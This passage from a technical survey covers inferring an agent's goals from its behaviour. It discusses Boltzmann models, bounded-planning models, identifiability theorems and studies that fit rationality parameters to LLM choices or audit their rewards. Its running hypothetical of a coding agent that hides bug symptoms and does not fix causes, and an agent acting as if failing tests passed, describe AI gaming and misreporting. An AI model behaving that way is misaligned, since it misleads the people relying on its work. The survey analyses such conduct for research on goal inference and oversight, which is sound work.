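It also suggests a risk for systems like LAIP, in which an LLM supplies the likelihoods. If the LLM overestimates how well others choose, it is in effect using too high a β. In the test-file example, this error makes the difference between giving goal A a probability of 0.77 and 0.31. CLIPS guards against the error by treating β as unknown, and an observer with enough recorded runs could estimate β from the agent's choices.

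The models in these tests were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. All date from 2024 and are several generations behind those in use at the end of 2026. Liu and colleagues also found that the assumption depends on who is choosing. When they told GPT-4o that the choices came from monkeys, its predictions became less rational and moved closer to people's actual choices. An LLM observer may well make yet another assumption about LLM agents, and we can tell whether it is a good one only by comparing it with those agents' recorded actions.

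## Models of agents that plan badly or inconsistently

A Boltzmann policy models all mistakes as independent random slips by an agent that knows how good each action is. But many real mistakes are systematic. For example, a chess player who overlooks a win because it is six moves ahead will probably overlook it again in the same position.

Researchers have therefore tried models that instead place the error in the agent's search for a plan, in its beliefs, or in how it weighs rewards over time. These models can avoid some false inferences, but only if the observer correctly guesses what kind of mistake the agent makes.

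### When a systematic error looks like a preference

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent that chooses an orange star over a blue one in a maze where both are easy to find. In another maze, the best route to the orange star is just as short but harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. A Boltzmann model can't explain the switch, because its probabilities depend on the value of each action and not on how hard that value is to work out.

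An error like this can reverse the inferred goal. Suppose a coding agent values repairing the cause of a bug one unit more than hiding the symptom. It stops searching after a few files, so when the cause is further away, it knows only how to hide the symptom. An observer watches it handle ten bugs. The agent repairs the two that have nearby causes and hides the symptoms of the other eight, whose causes are too far away for it to find.

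The observer starts by assigning equal probability to two goals, one in which repairing a unit is worth more and one in which hiding a unit is worth more, and uses β = 2.

| Observer's model of error | Odds after the two nearby bugs | Odds after all ten bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 55 to 1 for repairing | About 160,000 to 1 for hiding |
| Search stops after a few files | 55 to 1 for repairing | 55 to 1 for repairing |

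Under the limited-search model, an agent that hasn't found the cause will hide the symptom whichever goal it has, so the eight distant bugs are not evidence for either goal. The random-slips model treats each of them as a free choice between fixing the cause and hiding the symptom, so more data only strengthens the wrong conclusion, as in the test-file example.

Estimating β from the data doesn't help, because the best fit is an agent that prefers hiding bugs and does so 80% of the time. This predictor would look calibrated on new bugs if 20% of them had nearby causes. But if someone gave the agent a better search tool, it would start repairing most bugs, while the predicted rate of hiding would still be 80%.

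### Search that stops early and replans

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the error in the planning. Their simulated agent works like this:

1. It draws a random search budget, the number of states it will examine before it stops. Very long searches are rare.
2. It searches for a route to its goal $g$ with a randomised version of A*, a standard planning algorithm. The probability of exploring state $s$ next is proportional to $\exp(-f(s,g)/\gamma)$, where $f$ is the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost, and $\gamma$ sets how random the search is.
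3. When the budget runs out, it follows the partial plan it has found.
4. At the end of that plan, or if something unexpected happens, it draws a new budget and plans again.

The agent carries out each partial plan without error, but the plan itself can be bad. In one maze, the agent uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to a gem, because it stopped searching before finding that it needed to collect two other keys first.

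To infer the goal exactly, an observer would have to add up the probabilities of every plan the agent might have made. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate this sum with a particle filter called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). Each particle is a hypothesis about the agent's goal and partial plan.

1. Draw a set of particles from the prior over goals.
2. Whenever the agent acts, extend any particle's plan that has run out, and use each plan to predict what the agent's situation will be.
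3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability that its prediction gives to what the observer actually sees.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, copy those and drop the weak ones. The observer can also try new goals, or new plans from the point where a particle departed from the observed path.
5. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by particles with that goal.

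The observer extends a plan only when it needs the next step, so it never has to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

The difference from a Boltzmann model is clearest when an agent turns back. In one maze, the agent first picked up a key that suggested it wanted a yellow gem, then backtracked for a second key it needed for a blue gem. As the agent backtracked, SIPS's inference switched to the blue gem, as did human observers' judgements. The Boltzmann baseline still rated yellow as more likely, because it assumes random slips that make an agent fairly likely to undo its own moves. Across ten paths, SIPS's inferences correlated at 0.89 with the average judgements of eight people, and the baseline's at 0.51.

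The accuracy results are more mixed. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path, and the average probability it gave that goal. The Boltzmann baseline had an unrealistic advantage here because it had the full paths in advance and could concentrate its planning on the states that mattered.

| Task | SIPS: ranked first | SIPS: probability | Boltzmann: ranked first | Boltzmann: probability |
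|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67% | 0.62 | 86% | 0.81 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 74% | 0.61 | 80% | 0.42 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 91% | 0.90 | 96% | 0.45 |
| Detecting network intrusions | 87% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.53 |

With enough computation, the Boltzmann model identified the right goal more often. However, it was severely underconfident in the intrusion task, where it identified the true goal every time but gave it an average probability of only 0.53. Without advance access to the paths, its planner failed to converge on that task, and the model ranked the true goal first in 5% of cases.

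These tests also favour SIPS, because the imperfect paths came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes, with the same settings. SIPS still did well on paths from five people, ranking the true goal first in 79% of the gem mazes and 73% of the word puzzles. But when the simulated agents in the word puzzles used a cruder estimate of the distance to the goal than SIPS assumed, SIPS's accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. An observer of an LLM agent doesn't have comparable knowledge of how the agent searches.

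### Inferring how far an agent plans

Jacob and colleagues treat the computation budget $b$ as another unknown and infer it along with the rewards $R$:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_b P(b)\,\pi(a \mid s; R, b).$$

Testing many planning budgets is practical if the planner is an anytime algorithm, one that can stop at any point and still return a usable answer. A search to depth 20 passes through every smaller depth, so testing all twenty budgets takes no longer than testing the largest.

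In simulated mazes with five exits, the method predicted 44% of held-out moves exactly, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model with a fitted β. It also recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly. The fitted β was about the same for agents that looked one step ahead as for those that looked twenty, so it did not indicate how far they planned. These results are a best case because the simulated agents used exactly the search procedure that the method assumes.

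The gains on human behaviour were much smaller. In chess, the method predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for a method that fitted a different setting of the same search algorithm and 42.1% for a neural network that imitated human moves without search. The inferred budgets still made sense, since they were larger for stronger players and for games with more time per move. A model can therefore describe how an agent plans and still predict its next action only slightly better than imitation does.

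An agent can also make errors both in choosing a strategy and in carrying it out. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) models each with a separate Boltzmann distribution. It infers the intent behind one to three demonstrations so that a robot can repeat the task in a new scene. The same split could suit a coding agent that picks a poor approach and then executes it flawlessly, because a single β describes such an agent badly.

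### False beliefs, changing preferences and learning

Some agents act badly because they have false beliefs, as the delivery drone with the mislabelled map did. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for such beliefs when inferring an agent's preferences.

These models also cover choices that are inconsistent over time. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward $u$ that is $d$ steps away is worth $u/(1+kd)$ to the agent now, where $k$ measures its impatience. For example, an agent with $k = 1$ might choose between a quick workaround worth 5 and a proper repair worth 10 that arrives three steps later. When the workaround is five steps away, the two are worth 0.83 and 1.11, so the agent plans to do the repair. When the workaround is available immediately, they are worth 5 and 2.5, so the agent takes the workaround, although its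 utilities have not changed. With a constant discount rate, the ratio between the two values would stay the same as the rewards came closer, and the agent would never reverse its plan. An observer who assumes a constant rate has to treat the reversal as a mistake or a change of goal.

Goal recognition faces a related problem when an agent's path is inefficient for every candidate goal. A recogniser with a fixed β may then assign high probability to whichever goal fits the path least badly. Masters and Sardina's *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* lowers the recogniser's certainty as the agent's behaviour becomes less rational.

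All of these models assume that the agent's way of choosing stays fixed while the observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead studies an agent that starts out acting poorly and improves. It proves that an observer can recover the reward function in some versions of the problem, and that no such guarantee is possible in others. An LLM agent that works out a repository's build system over fifty tool calls similarly improves as it learns, so its early actions are weaker evidence about its goal than its later ones.

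### What a fitted β measures in a language model

Several groups have estimated parameters like β from language models' choices. Economists call the Boltzmann rule quantal response, and psychologists call its parameter the inverse temperature. Below, β denotes the parameter in work from both fields.

Language models have a temperature of their own. Before producing a token, the model gives every candidate $j$ a score $z_j$, called a logit, and the software then samples a token with probability

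$$P(j) = \frac{\exp(z_j/t)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/t)}.$$

Suppose each token stands for an action and the logits are proportional to utility, so that $z_j = \kappa u_j$. Sampling at temperature $t$ is then a Boltzmann policy with $\beta = \kappa/t$. Here κ measures how strongly the model's scores follow utility, while the developer or provider sets $t$. Only the ratio can be inferred from choices alone, so a β of 4 could mean κ = 4 at temperature 1 or κ = 2 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the highest-scoring token is always chosen, so β is infinite even if the model barely distinguishes between the options.

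Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, measured this effect in GPT-4o-mini. The model saw a coloured ball and had to say which of two boxes it came from, in 400 scenarios with 20 repeats each. The fitted β was close to infinite at temperature 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1. β fell as temperature rose, as expected, but if it were inversely proportional to temperature (κ/t), halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would have doubled β to 17.9. So the model's logits probably weren't proportional to utility, even in this simple task.

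Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, estimated β along with the model's beliefs and utilities from 300 choices at each of five temperatures. The tasks were deciding which insurance claims to investigate and choosing between gambles on urns. For GPT-4o, β fell as temperature rose in both tasks, from about 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at 1.5 in the urn task. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were inconclusive, and on insurance claims the study could have reliably detected only an effect larger than the one in GPT-4o.

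In Helzner's design, the model wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble and then chose based on those assessments, so a higher temperature could change its apparent beliefs as well as its final choice. The same is true of any agent that reasons in text before it acts. A researcher could also estimate β for GPT-4o fairly precisely from its choices but learn little about its beliefs or utilities.

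### Why β need not transfer between tasks

A β estimated from a game scored in points cannot be applied to a task scored in euros until someone relates the two scales. The fit also depends on whether the researcher has assumed the right utilities, which is a harder problem.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested seven models on several games. In a bluffing game, each player receives a number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides when to challenge the opponent's claim. Five models produced usable data, and their fitted β ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini.

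The same five models all had a β of about 0 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains in a single round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A β of 0 should mean random play, yet the models cooperated at least 85% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 99.5% of cases. This is probably because the assumed utilities usually favoured defection. Steady cooperation then looks worse than random play, so the fitted β fell to 0, the lowest value allowed. The low β here reflects a wrong assumption about the models' goal rather than noisy behaviour.

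The bluffing results don't generalise well either, even within the game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested whether the fitted models could predict, in held-out games, whether a player with a low number would bluff. For GPT-4o-mini, the quantal response model had a log score of 0.693, the same as a coin flip. A predictor that used only GPT-4o-mini's average bluff rate did better, scoring 0.363. No version of quantal response or equilibrium play clearly beat this baseline for any LLM with reliable data. Rewording the rules also raised GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate from 8% to about two thirds, but hardly changed Claude Haiku's.

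Bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, make it possible to fit a learning rate as well. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 a hundred choices between two planets that sometimes held gold. In their model, the estimated value $V$ of the chosen planet moves towards the latest reward $r$ by a fraction $A$, the learning rate:

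$$V \leftarrow V + A(r - V).$$

A Boltzmann rule then picks the next planet. The fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.33, and β was at or near 5 in nearly every setting, including most settings with a temperature of 2.

The researchers capped β at 5. They describe the result as genuine over-determinism, but also say that further work should check whether it comes from a misspecified model. A simple calculation supports misspecification. When both planets gave a reward a quarter of the time, a player with β = 5 that valued its favourite planet at 0.25 and the other at zero would still switch on about 22% of trials. At temperature 0, DeepSeek switched after only 3% of its losses. A habit of repeating the last choice would produce this behaviour, but the fitted model has no term for habit, so β probably rises to its limit to compensate.

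A fitted preference may also reflect the prompt rather than the model. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B forage along a path where going further brought more reward and a greater risk of attack. They estimated a risk parameter from its choices, where higher values meant bolder play. The estimate was 0.65 with no persona in the prompt, 0.33 with a cautious persona and 1.40 with a bold one. They chose these personas because the resulting behaviour was clearly different, so the range shows how far a prompt can move the estimate rather than how much it varies in ordinary use. The learning rate without a persona was 0.71, more than twice the highest value in the bandit study, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

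These experiments didn't involve tools, and they used models several generations behind the best ones at the end of 2026. The mix of preference and temperature follows from how sampling works, so it will affect newer models wherever developers sample their outputs the same way. The values of β will probably be different for newer models.

### Which errors of LLM agents these models can represent

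| Error | Model that could represent it | Likely conclusion of a Boltzmann observer |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation from sampling | Boltzmann policy | β is low |
| Stopping a search too early | Limited search budget | The agent prefers whatever is close by |
| Misreading a tool's output | False beliefs, if the observer lists that misreading | The agent wanted the result of its mistake |
| Losing an instruction from a long context | Changing goals | The agent stopped caring about the instruction |
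| Following irrelevant text | None of those above | The agent values whatever the text mentioned |

Models that assume noisy choices or short searches fit LLM agents best, because LLM agents sample their outputs randomly and sometimes run out of steps or tokens before they finish exploring. But a search-budget model has to specify how the agent searches, and nobody has shown that an LLM agent exploring a repository behaves like A* or any other standard algorithm.

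Models of false belief and changing goals can describe the other errors after the fact. If a test log shows three failures and the agent acts as if every test passed, an observer can attribute that belief to it. But the usual models derive an agent's beliefs from what it has seen and assume it reads this correctly, so they give no reason to expect a misreading in a 4,000-line log rather than a four-line one. If the agent stops following an instruction, an observer can explain this as a change of goal, but then wouldn't expect the old behaviour to return as soon as someone repeats the instruction.

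Distraction is even harder for a Boltzmann model to capture, because adding an irrelevant paragraph to a web page doesn't change the value of any action and so can't change the model's predictions. If the paragraph does change what the agent does, the model can fit the change only with a lower β or a spurious preference.

Faults in the scaffold can produce the same kind of illusion. Pechon-Elkins and Chun originally reported that the model Kimi K2 defected strategically in the prisoner's dilemma, with a β of 1.10. They withdrew the result after checking the transcripts and finding that 78% of the model's replies were empty. The model had used up its 1,024-token limit on hidden reasoning, and the program running the game had recorded each missing answer as a defection.

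One remedy is to add a separate term for failures, and Wang and colleagues suggest something similar for bandit tasks. With probability $\varepsilon$ the agent's action comes from a failure distribution $q$ instead of its goal:

$$P(a \mid h) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_g(a \mid h) + \varepsilon\, q(a \mid h).$$

For Kimi K2, $q$ would put all its probability on defection and $\varepsilon$ would be about 0.78. This stops the failures from distorting the inferred goal, but a constant $\varepsilon$ can't predict when the next failure will happen. Predicting that would require $\varepsilon$ to depend on conditions such as the length of the run, the size of the last tool result and the number of tokens left, and an agent's goal contains no information about these.

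## What theory says behaviour cannot reveal

More data doesn't always correct a wrongly inferred goal, as the example of the coding agent with limited search showed. To find out how far this problem extends, theorists usually make the unrealistic assumption that the observer knows the agent's complete policy in one environment. Even then, several goals can fit that policy, and they may imply different actions in other environments.

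### Many goals fit the same optimal behaviour

Any constant reward satisfies the optimality condition in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), because every state then has the same long-run value and no action is better than any other. If two reward functions satisfy the condition, so does their sum. Infinitely many reward functions therefore fit the same behaviour, and we can't tell from the data which one is correct.

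Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that doubling every state's reward, or adding 5 to each, changes no choice in any environment. But the paper also describes an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to square x. Some of the shortest paths pass through another square, y. The agent may value only x, or it may place some value on y too. Both possibilities fit its behaviour in this maze, but they predict different behaviour in a maze where x is far away and y is close.

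An agent that makes random mistakes can reveal more about its reward function than one that never does. An optimal agent's choices show only which action is best. A Boltzmann agent chooses better actions more often, so its choice rates also show how much better they are. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that an observer who knows a Boltzmann agent's full policy and models it correctly can recover how its reward function ranks every possible policy. The observer generally can't recover this ranking from an optimal agent's policy.

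Ambiguity about a goal doesn't always affect predictions. Suppose the observer still can't tell whether the booking agent chooses by price, arrival time or list order. If one flight in a new search is the cheapest, the earliest to arrive and the first in the list, and each explanation gives it a 95% chance of being chosen, the prediction is 95% however likely the observer thinks each explanation is. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes a similar point about imitation, where an inferred reward can be useful even if it isn't the agent's real one.

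### Choosing environments that separate the goals

When the surviving goals disagree, the observer can look for an environment that separates them. Amin and Singh prove how well this works for an experimenter who can connect a fixed set of $d$ states in any way:

1. Pair up the states, and let the agent either stay in its state or move to the other one in the pair. Its choice shows which it prefers. Repeating this with the preferred states finds the best state, and a similar knockout finds the worst.
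2. In each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Adjust the odds until the two options are about equally attractive. Those odds give the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

Each environment tests many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. A thousand states and an error of 0.01 would take about 27 environments. Using only one environment can leave much more uncertainty. In simulated 10-by-10 mazes where the best square was worth 10, the best of 1,300 methods that used a single maze misjudged the value of some square by more than 5.

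Developers can run such experiments more easily on LLM agents than on people, since they can restart a run from the same point with different tools. But the proof assumes that the agent is optimal and has the same reward function in every environment. If rewording a tool's description changes what the agent pursues, the combined results could point to a goal that the agent doesn't have in any of the environments.

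### Separating the goal from the planning

Observing an agent in new environments reveals less about its goals if the observer must also work out how it plans. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a policy $\pi$ into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour can't rule out any reward function, because one possible planner outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward.

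Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy $\pi$, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. Some useless explanations come very close to that minimum. In one, the reward is always zero and the agent simply follows $\pi$. In another, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each action that $\pi$ prescribes and always takes the largest immediate reward. Reversing the signs also takes very little code: if a planner with reward $R$ fits the policy, so does the reward $-R$ with a planner that flips the sign of its reward before planning.

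A realistic explanation must specify where and how badly the agent fails to serve its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer than useless explanations, though they don't prove it. Their comparison depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since a contrived language could make any explanation short. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour, such as what counts as roughly rational.

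The theorem limits what an observer can learn about the agent's goal more than what the observer can predict, because the observer already knows the policy and can predict every action in the original environment. The explanations may predict different behaviour when the agent's abilities change, for example if the coding agent that repairs only bugs with nearby causes gets a better search tool.

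| How the agent plans | What it wants | Prediction for distant bugs with the new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Searches a few files, then picks the best option found | To repair causes | Repairs them |
| Searches everything, then picks the best option | To repair nearby causes and hide other symptoms | Hides the symptoms |
| Follows a fixed routine | Nothing | Hides the symptoms |
| Searches a few files, then picks the worst option found | To hide symptoms | Repairs them |

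The perverse agent that wants to hide symptoms behaves exactly like the sensible one that wants to repair causes, so someone who only wants to predict behaviour doesn't need to choose between them. Someone who wants to give the inferred goal to a second, competent agent does need to choose. Installing the tool would test explanations whose predictions differ. But the observer could keep any explanation that failed by changing its planner afterwards, so a fair test has to fix both the goal and the planner in advance.

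### Small errors in the assumed planner

An observer who assumes a particular planner will probably get it slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate studied how large the resulting error in the inferred reward can be. They measured the distance between two reward functions by comparing how they rank all possible policies. A distance of 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the opposite ranking, and almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

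A coding agent can submit a fix immediately or run the tests first. We can turn any reward function for this agent into a second one by adding 90 for starting the tests and subtracting 100 for submitting afterwards. If the agent's discount factor is 0.9, meaning it multiplies next-step rewards by 0.9, the changes cancel, since $90 - 0.9 \times 100 = 0$, and it behaves the same under both reward functions. If the discount factor is 0.95, testing first is worth 5 units less under the second reward function. Multiplying both changes by a thousand increases the difference to 5,000 units.

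Suppose an agent's discount factor is 0.9 but the observer believes it is 0.95. Two different reward functions can produce the same behaviour in this agent, so the observer infers the same reward function in both cases. The two may be far apart by the observer's own standard, and then the inference is badly wrong for at least one of them. Skalse and Abate prove that no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one. This holds for optimal agents, Boltzmann agents and the agents that maximum entropy IRL assumes.

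A similar theorem covers an observer's errors about what actions lead to. On a slippery grid, an agent that steps right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each move, and another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they give the agent equal reason to step right. Without the slipping, stepping right would earn 1 under the first function and −1 under the second. An observer of an LLM agent could make this kind of error by misjudging how reliable the agent expects a tool to be.

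In these proofs, the inferred reward function is wrong but reproduces the observed policy exactly. More data from the same environment would therefore not expose the error, and bad predictions would begin only when the environment changed.

An error in β does much less harm in this setting. If the observer knows the full policy, a wrong β rescales the inferred reward function but doesn't change how it ranks policies. β made a large difference in the test-file example because the observer had seen only one action and the candidate goals had fixed values.

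These are worst-case theorems, so one pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if the pair strangely combines a huge bonus with a huge penalty. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such functions in advance may avoid some of the negative results, provided that the true reward function isn't ruled out too. Their longer paper also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors and a more accurate one reduced them. The theorems therefore show that an observer can't assume a small mistake is harmless, but not that a typical one is disastrous.

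### An optimal agent in a new situation

Bellot and colleagues give the observer more help. Their agent maximises expected utility without error, and the observer can see the utility $Y$, a number between 0 and 1, that each decision produces. The agent is also grounded, which means that it is right about the effects of its decisions in the original environment:

$$\hat P_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad \text{for every decision } d.$$

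Here $V$ stands for all the variables, $P_d$ for their true probabilities after decision $d$, and $\hat P_d$ for the agent's beliefs about those probabilities. The observer still doesn't know which causes the agent thinks produce these probabilities.

This gap is enough to make the medical AI unpredictable. The AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for five equally common types of patient. The observer can't see a patient's type. A second drug would fix everyone's blood pressure at a level that two of the types already have. The table lists the outcome of treatment 0, then of treatment 1, where 1 means a good outcome.

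| Patient type | Already at the drug's level? | Without the drug | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | No | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | No | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | No | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models match everything observed without the drug. They also make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure the drug wouldn't change. Nobody has observed the other three types at that blood pressure, so the models' predictions for them can differ. Once patients take the drug, an agent with model A chooses treatment 1 and an agent with model B chooses treatment 0.

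Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. Their Theorem 1 covers interventions that set some variables to known values $z$, as the drug does. For each decision $d$ in the original environment, let $k_d$ be the probability that $z$ holds and the agent sees context $c$, let $m_d$ be the average utility in those cases, and let $n_d$ be the probability that $z$ does not hold. When the agent sees $c$ in the new situation, the observer can rule out decision $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

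$$\underbrace{\frac{m_d\,k_d}{k_d+n_d}}_{\text{lowest possible utility of } d} \;>\; \underbrace{\frac{m_{d^*}\,k_{d^*}+n_{d^*}}{k_{d^*}+n_{d^*}}}_{\text{highest possible utility of } d^*}.$$

In words, the lowest utility $d$ could have must exceed the highest utility $d^*$ could have. The observer knows the utility from the record in cases where $z$ already held. In all other cases the intervention would change something and the utility could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the observer assumes 0 for $d$ and 1 for $d^*$.

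If there is no context and the outcome is either good or bad, the condition simplifies to

$$P_d(z, Y=1) + P_{d^*}(z, Y=0) > 1.$$

To rule out treatment 0, the observer adds 0.4, the share of patients who are at the drug's level and do well on treatment 1, to 0.2, the share who are at that level and do badly on treatment 0. The sum is 0.6, which is 0.4 short of the required 1. The sum for ruling out treatment 1 is 0.2. If decisions don't affect $z$, neither share can exceed $P(z)$, so the observer can rule something out only if the new condition already held in more than half of the observed cases.

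This requirement is hard to meet when predicting an LLM agent's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. For example, if a person has reviewed nearly all of a coding agent's observed changes, the record alone can't rule out any decision the agent might make in runs without a reviewer.

The observer can still narrow the range of possible values without making a firm prediction. In the medical example, the expected advantage of treatment 1 must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, rather than anywhere from −1 to 1. The range widens as the assumptions weaken. In the next table, a positive number would rule out the other treatment.

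| What the observer assumes | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's beliefs match the observed probabilities | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| They match to within 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| They match, but the agent pursues a proxy that is good in at least 90% of the cases with a good outcome | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| They match, but the agent's goal may be unrelated to the outcome | −1 | −1 |

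If an agent ignores differences smaller than $\lambda$, the advantage must exceed $\lambda$ rather than zero. An observer who knows only that some variable's causes will change, and not how, can never rule out any decision.

Observing the agent's behaviour in several environments in which it is grounded narrows the range, which supports Amin and Singh's case for experiments. Knowing the causal structure also narrows it, by eliminating some of the agent's possible models. An LLM agent probably shares many ordinary causal beliefs with people, so the full range may be too pessimistic. However, the theorem also assumes that the agent perfectly optimises a known utility. Limited search, changing goals and distraction would add to the uncertainty.

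### Measuring the remaining ambiguity

An inference method can at least report how much ambiguity remains. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, built such a method for language models. They trained models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. For each prompt, they paired a completion from the trained model, $o^+$, with one from the original model, $o^-$. They assumed a reward of $\theta \cdot \phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ is a list of features that a language model computes from the text, and a probability of preferring $o^+$ of

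$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha\,\theta\cdot[\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-)]\right)}.$$

This is a Boltzmann policy with two options and $\alpha$ in place of β. The method returns a probability distribution over the weights $\theta$ instead of a single estimate, and a wide distribution means that many reward functions still fit the data.

Bou and colleagues added the data in five rounds, and the distribution narrowed each time. For Llama-3.2-1B, the logarithm of the distribution's volume was −897 after five rounds, compared with −196 when they ran the inference in a single round. The two versions ranked similar shares of pairs correctly (75.2% with five rounds and 76.0% with one), so accuracy was a poor measure of how much ambiguity remained.

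The narrowing is weaker evidence than it appears. The measure combines the uncertainty of all the weights, so it can fall sharply while some weights remain almost as uncertain as before. A distribution can also narrow around the wrong answer if the assumed model is wrong, as it did over ten runs in the test-file example.

The probabilities for pairs differed from the actual frequencies by about 4 percentage points on average, which is good calibration. The reported Brier score of 0.053 is harder to interpret, because each of the 24.8% of pairs ranked wrongly should contribute at least 0.25, which would put the average above 0.06. Bou and colleagues may have rescaled the probabilities before scoring them.

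They also checked whether the inferred reward is more uncertain for unfamiliar text. Its variance correlated at 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the method, because the variance of a weighted sum grows as its features move away from their average. In a more informative test, they planted irrelevant keywords in some of the texts. The variance identified the marked texts with a concordance index of 0.86 to 0.88, while a toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58, little better than guessing.

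Finally, Bou and colleagues retrained the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words but make no sense. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the classifier itself. One would expect this failure if several reward functions fit the observed text but give different scores to text unlike it. But the first-round reward was also less accurate on the original pairs, so this ambiguity may not be the only cause.

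This was a favourable case for inferring a goal. Bou and colleagues had trained the models on a single numerical reward, the completions were only about 20 tokens long, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. The models did not use tools or plan over several steps. Applying the method to an LLM agent would require features that describe whole trajectories and a model of how the agent plans.

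## Experiments in tasks where the best action is known

In some small tasks, such as finding the way through a maze or stacking a few blocks, a computer can work out the best action in every situation. Researchers can give an LLM a goal in such a task and compare its actions with those of a perfect agent. They don't have to guess how much each action is worth, which removes a large source of error in inverse planning. Most of these experiments measure how strongly a known goal governs the model's actions. One also fits values to the model's choices and predicts held-out actions.

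### Goal-directedness as a gain in log score

Dennett's test for attributing a goal is whether doing so helps to predict behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this test into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is the improvement in log score over random guessing when the best-fitting Boltzmann policy for a goal predicts the agent's actions:

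$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy, $\pi_\beta$ is the Boltzmann policy for the utility function $u$, and $n$ is the number of available actions. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The measure gets its name from maximum entropy IRL, where it originated.

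In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The table shows how well several values of β predict the mouse's choice.

| β | Predicted probability of going towards the cheese | Expected log score | Gain over guessing |
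|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| ln 2 | 80% | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.527 | 0.166 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.818 | −0.125 |

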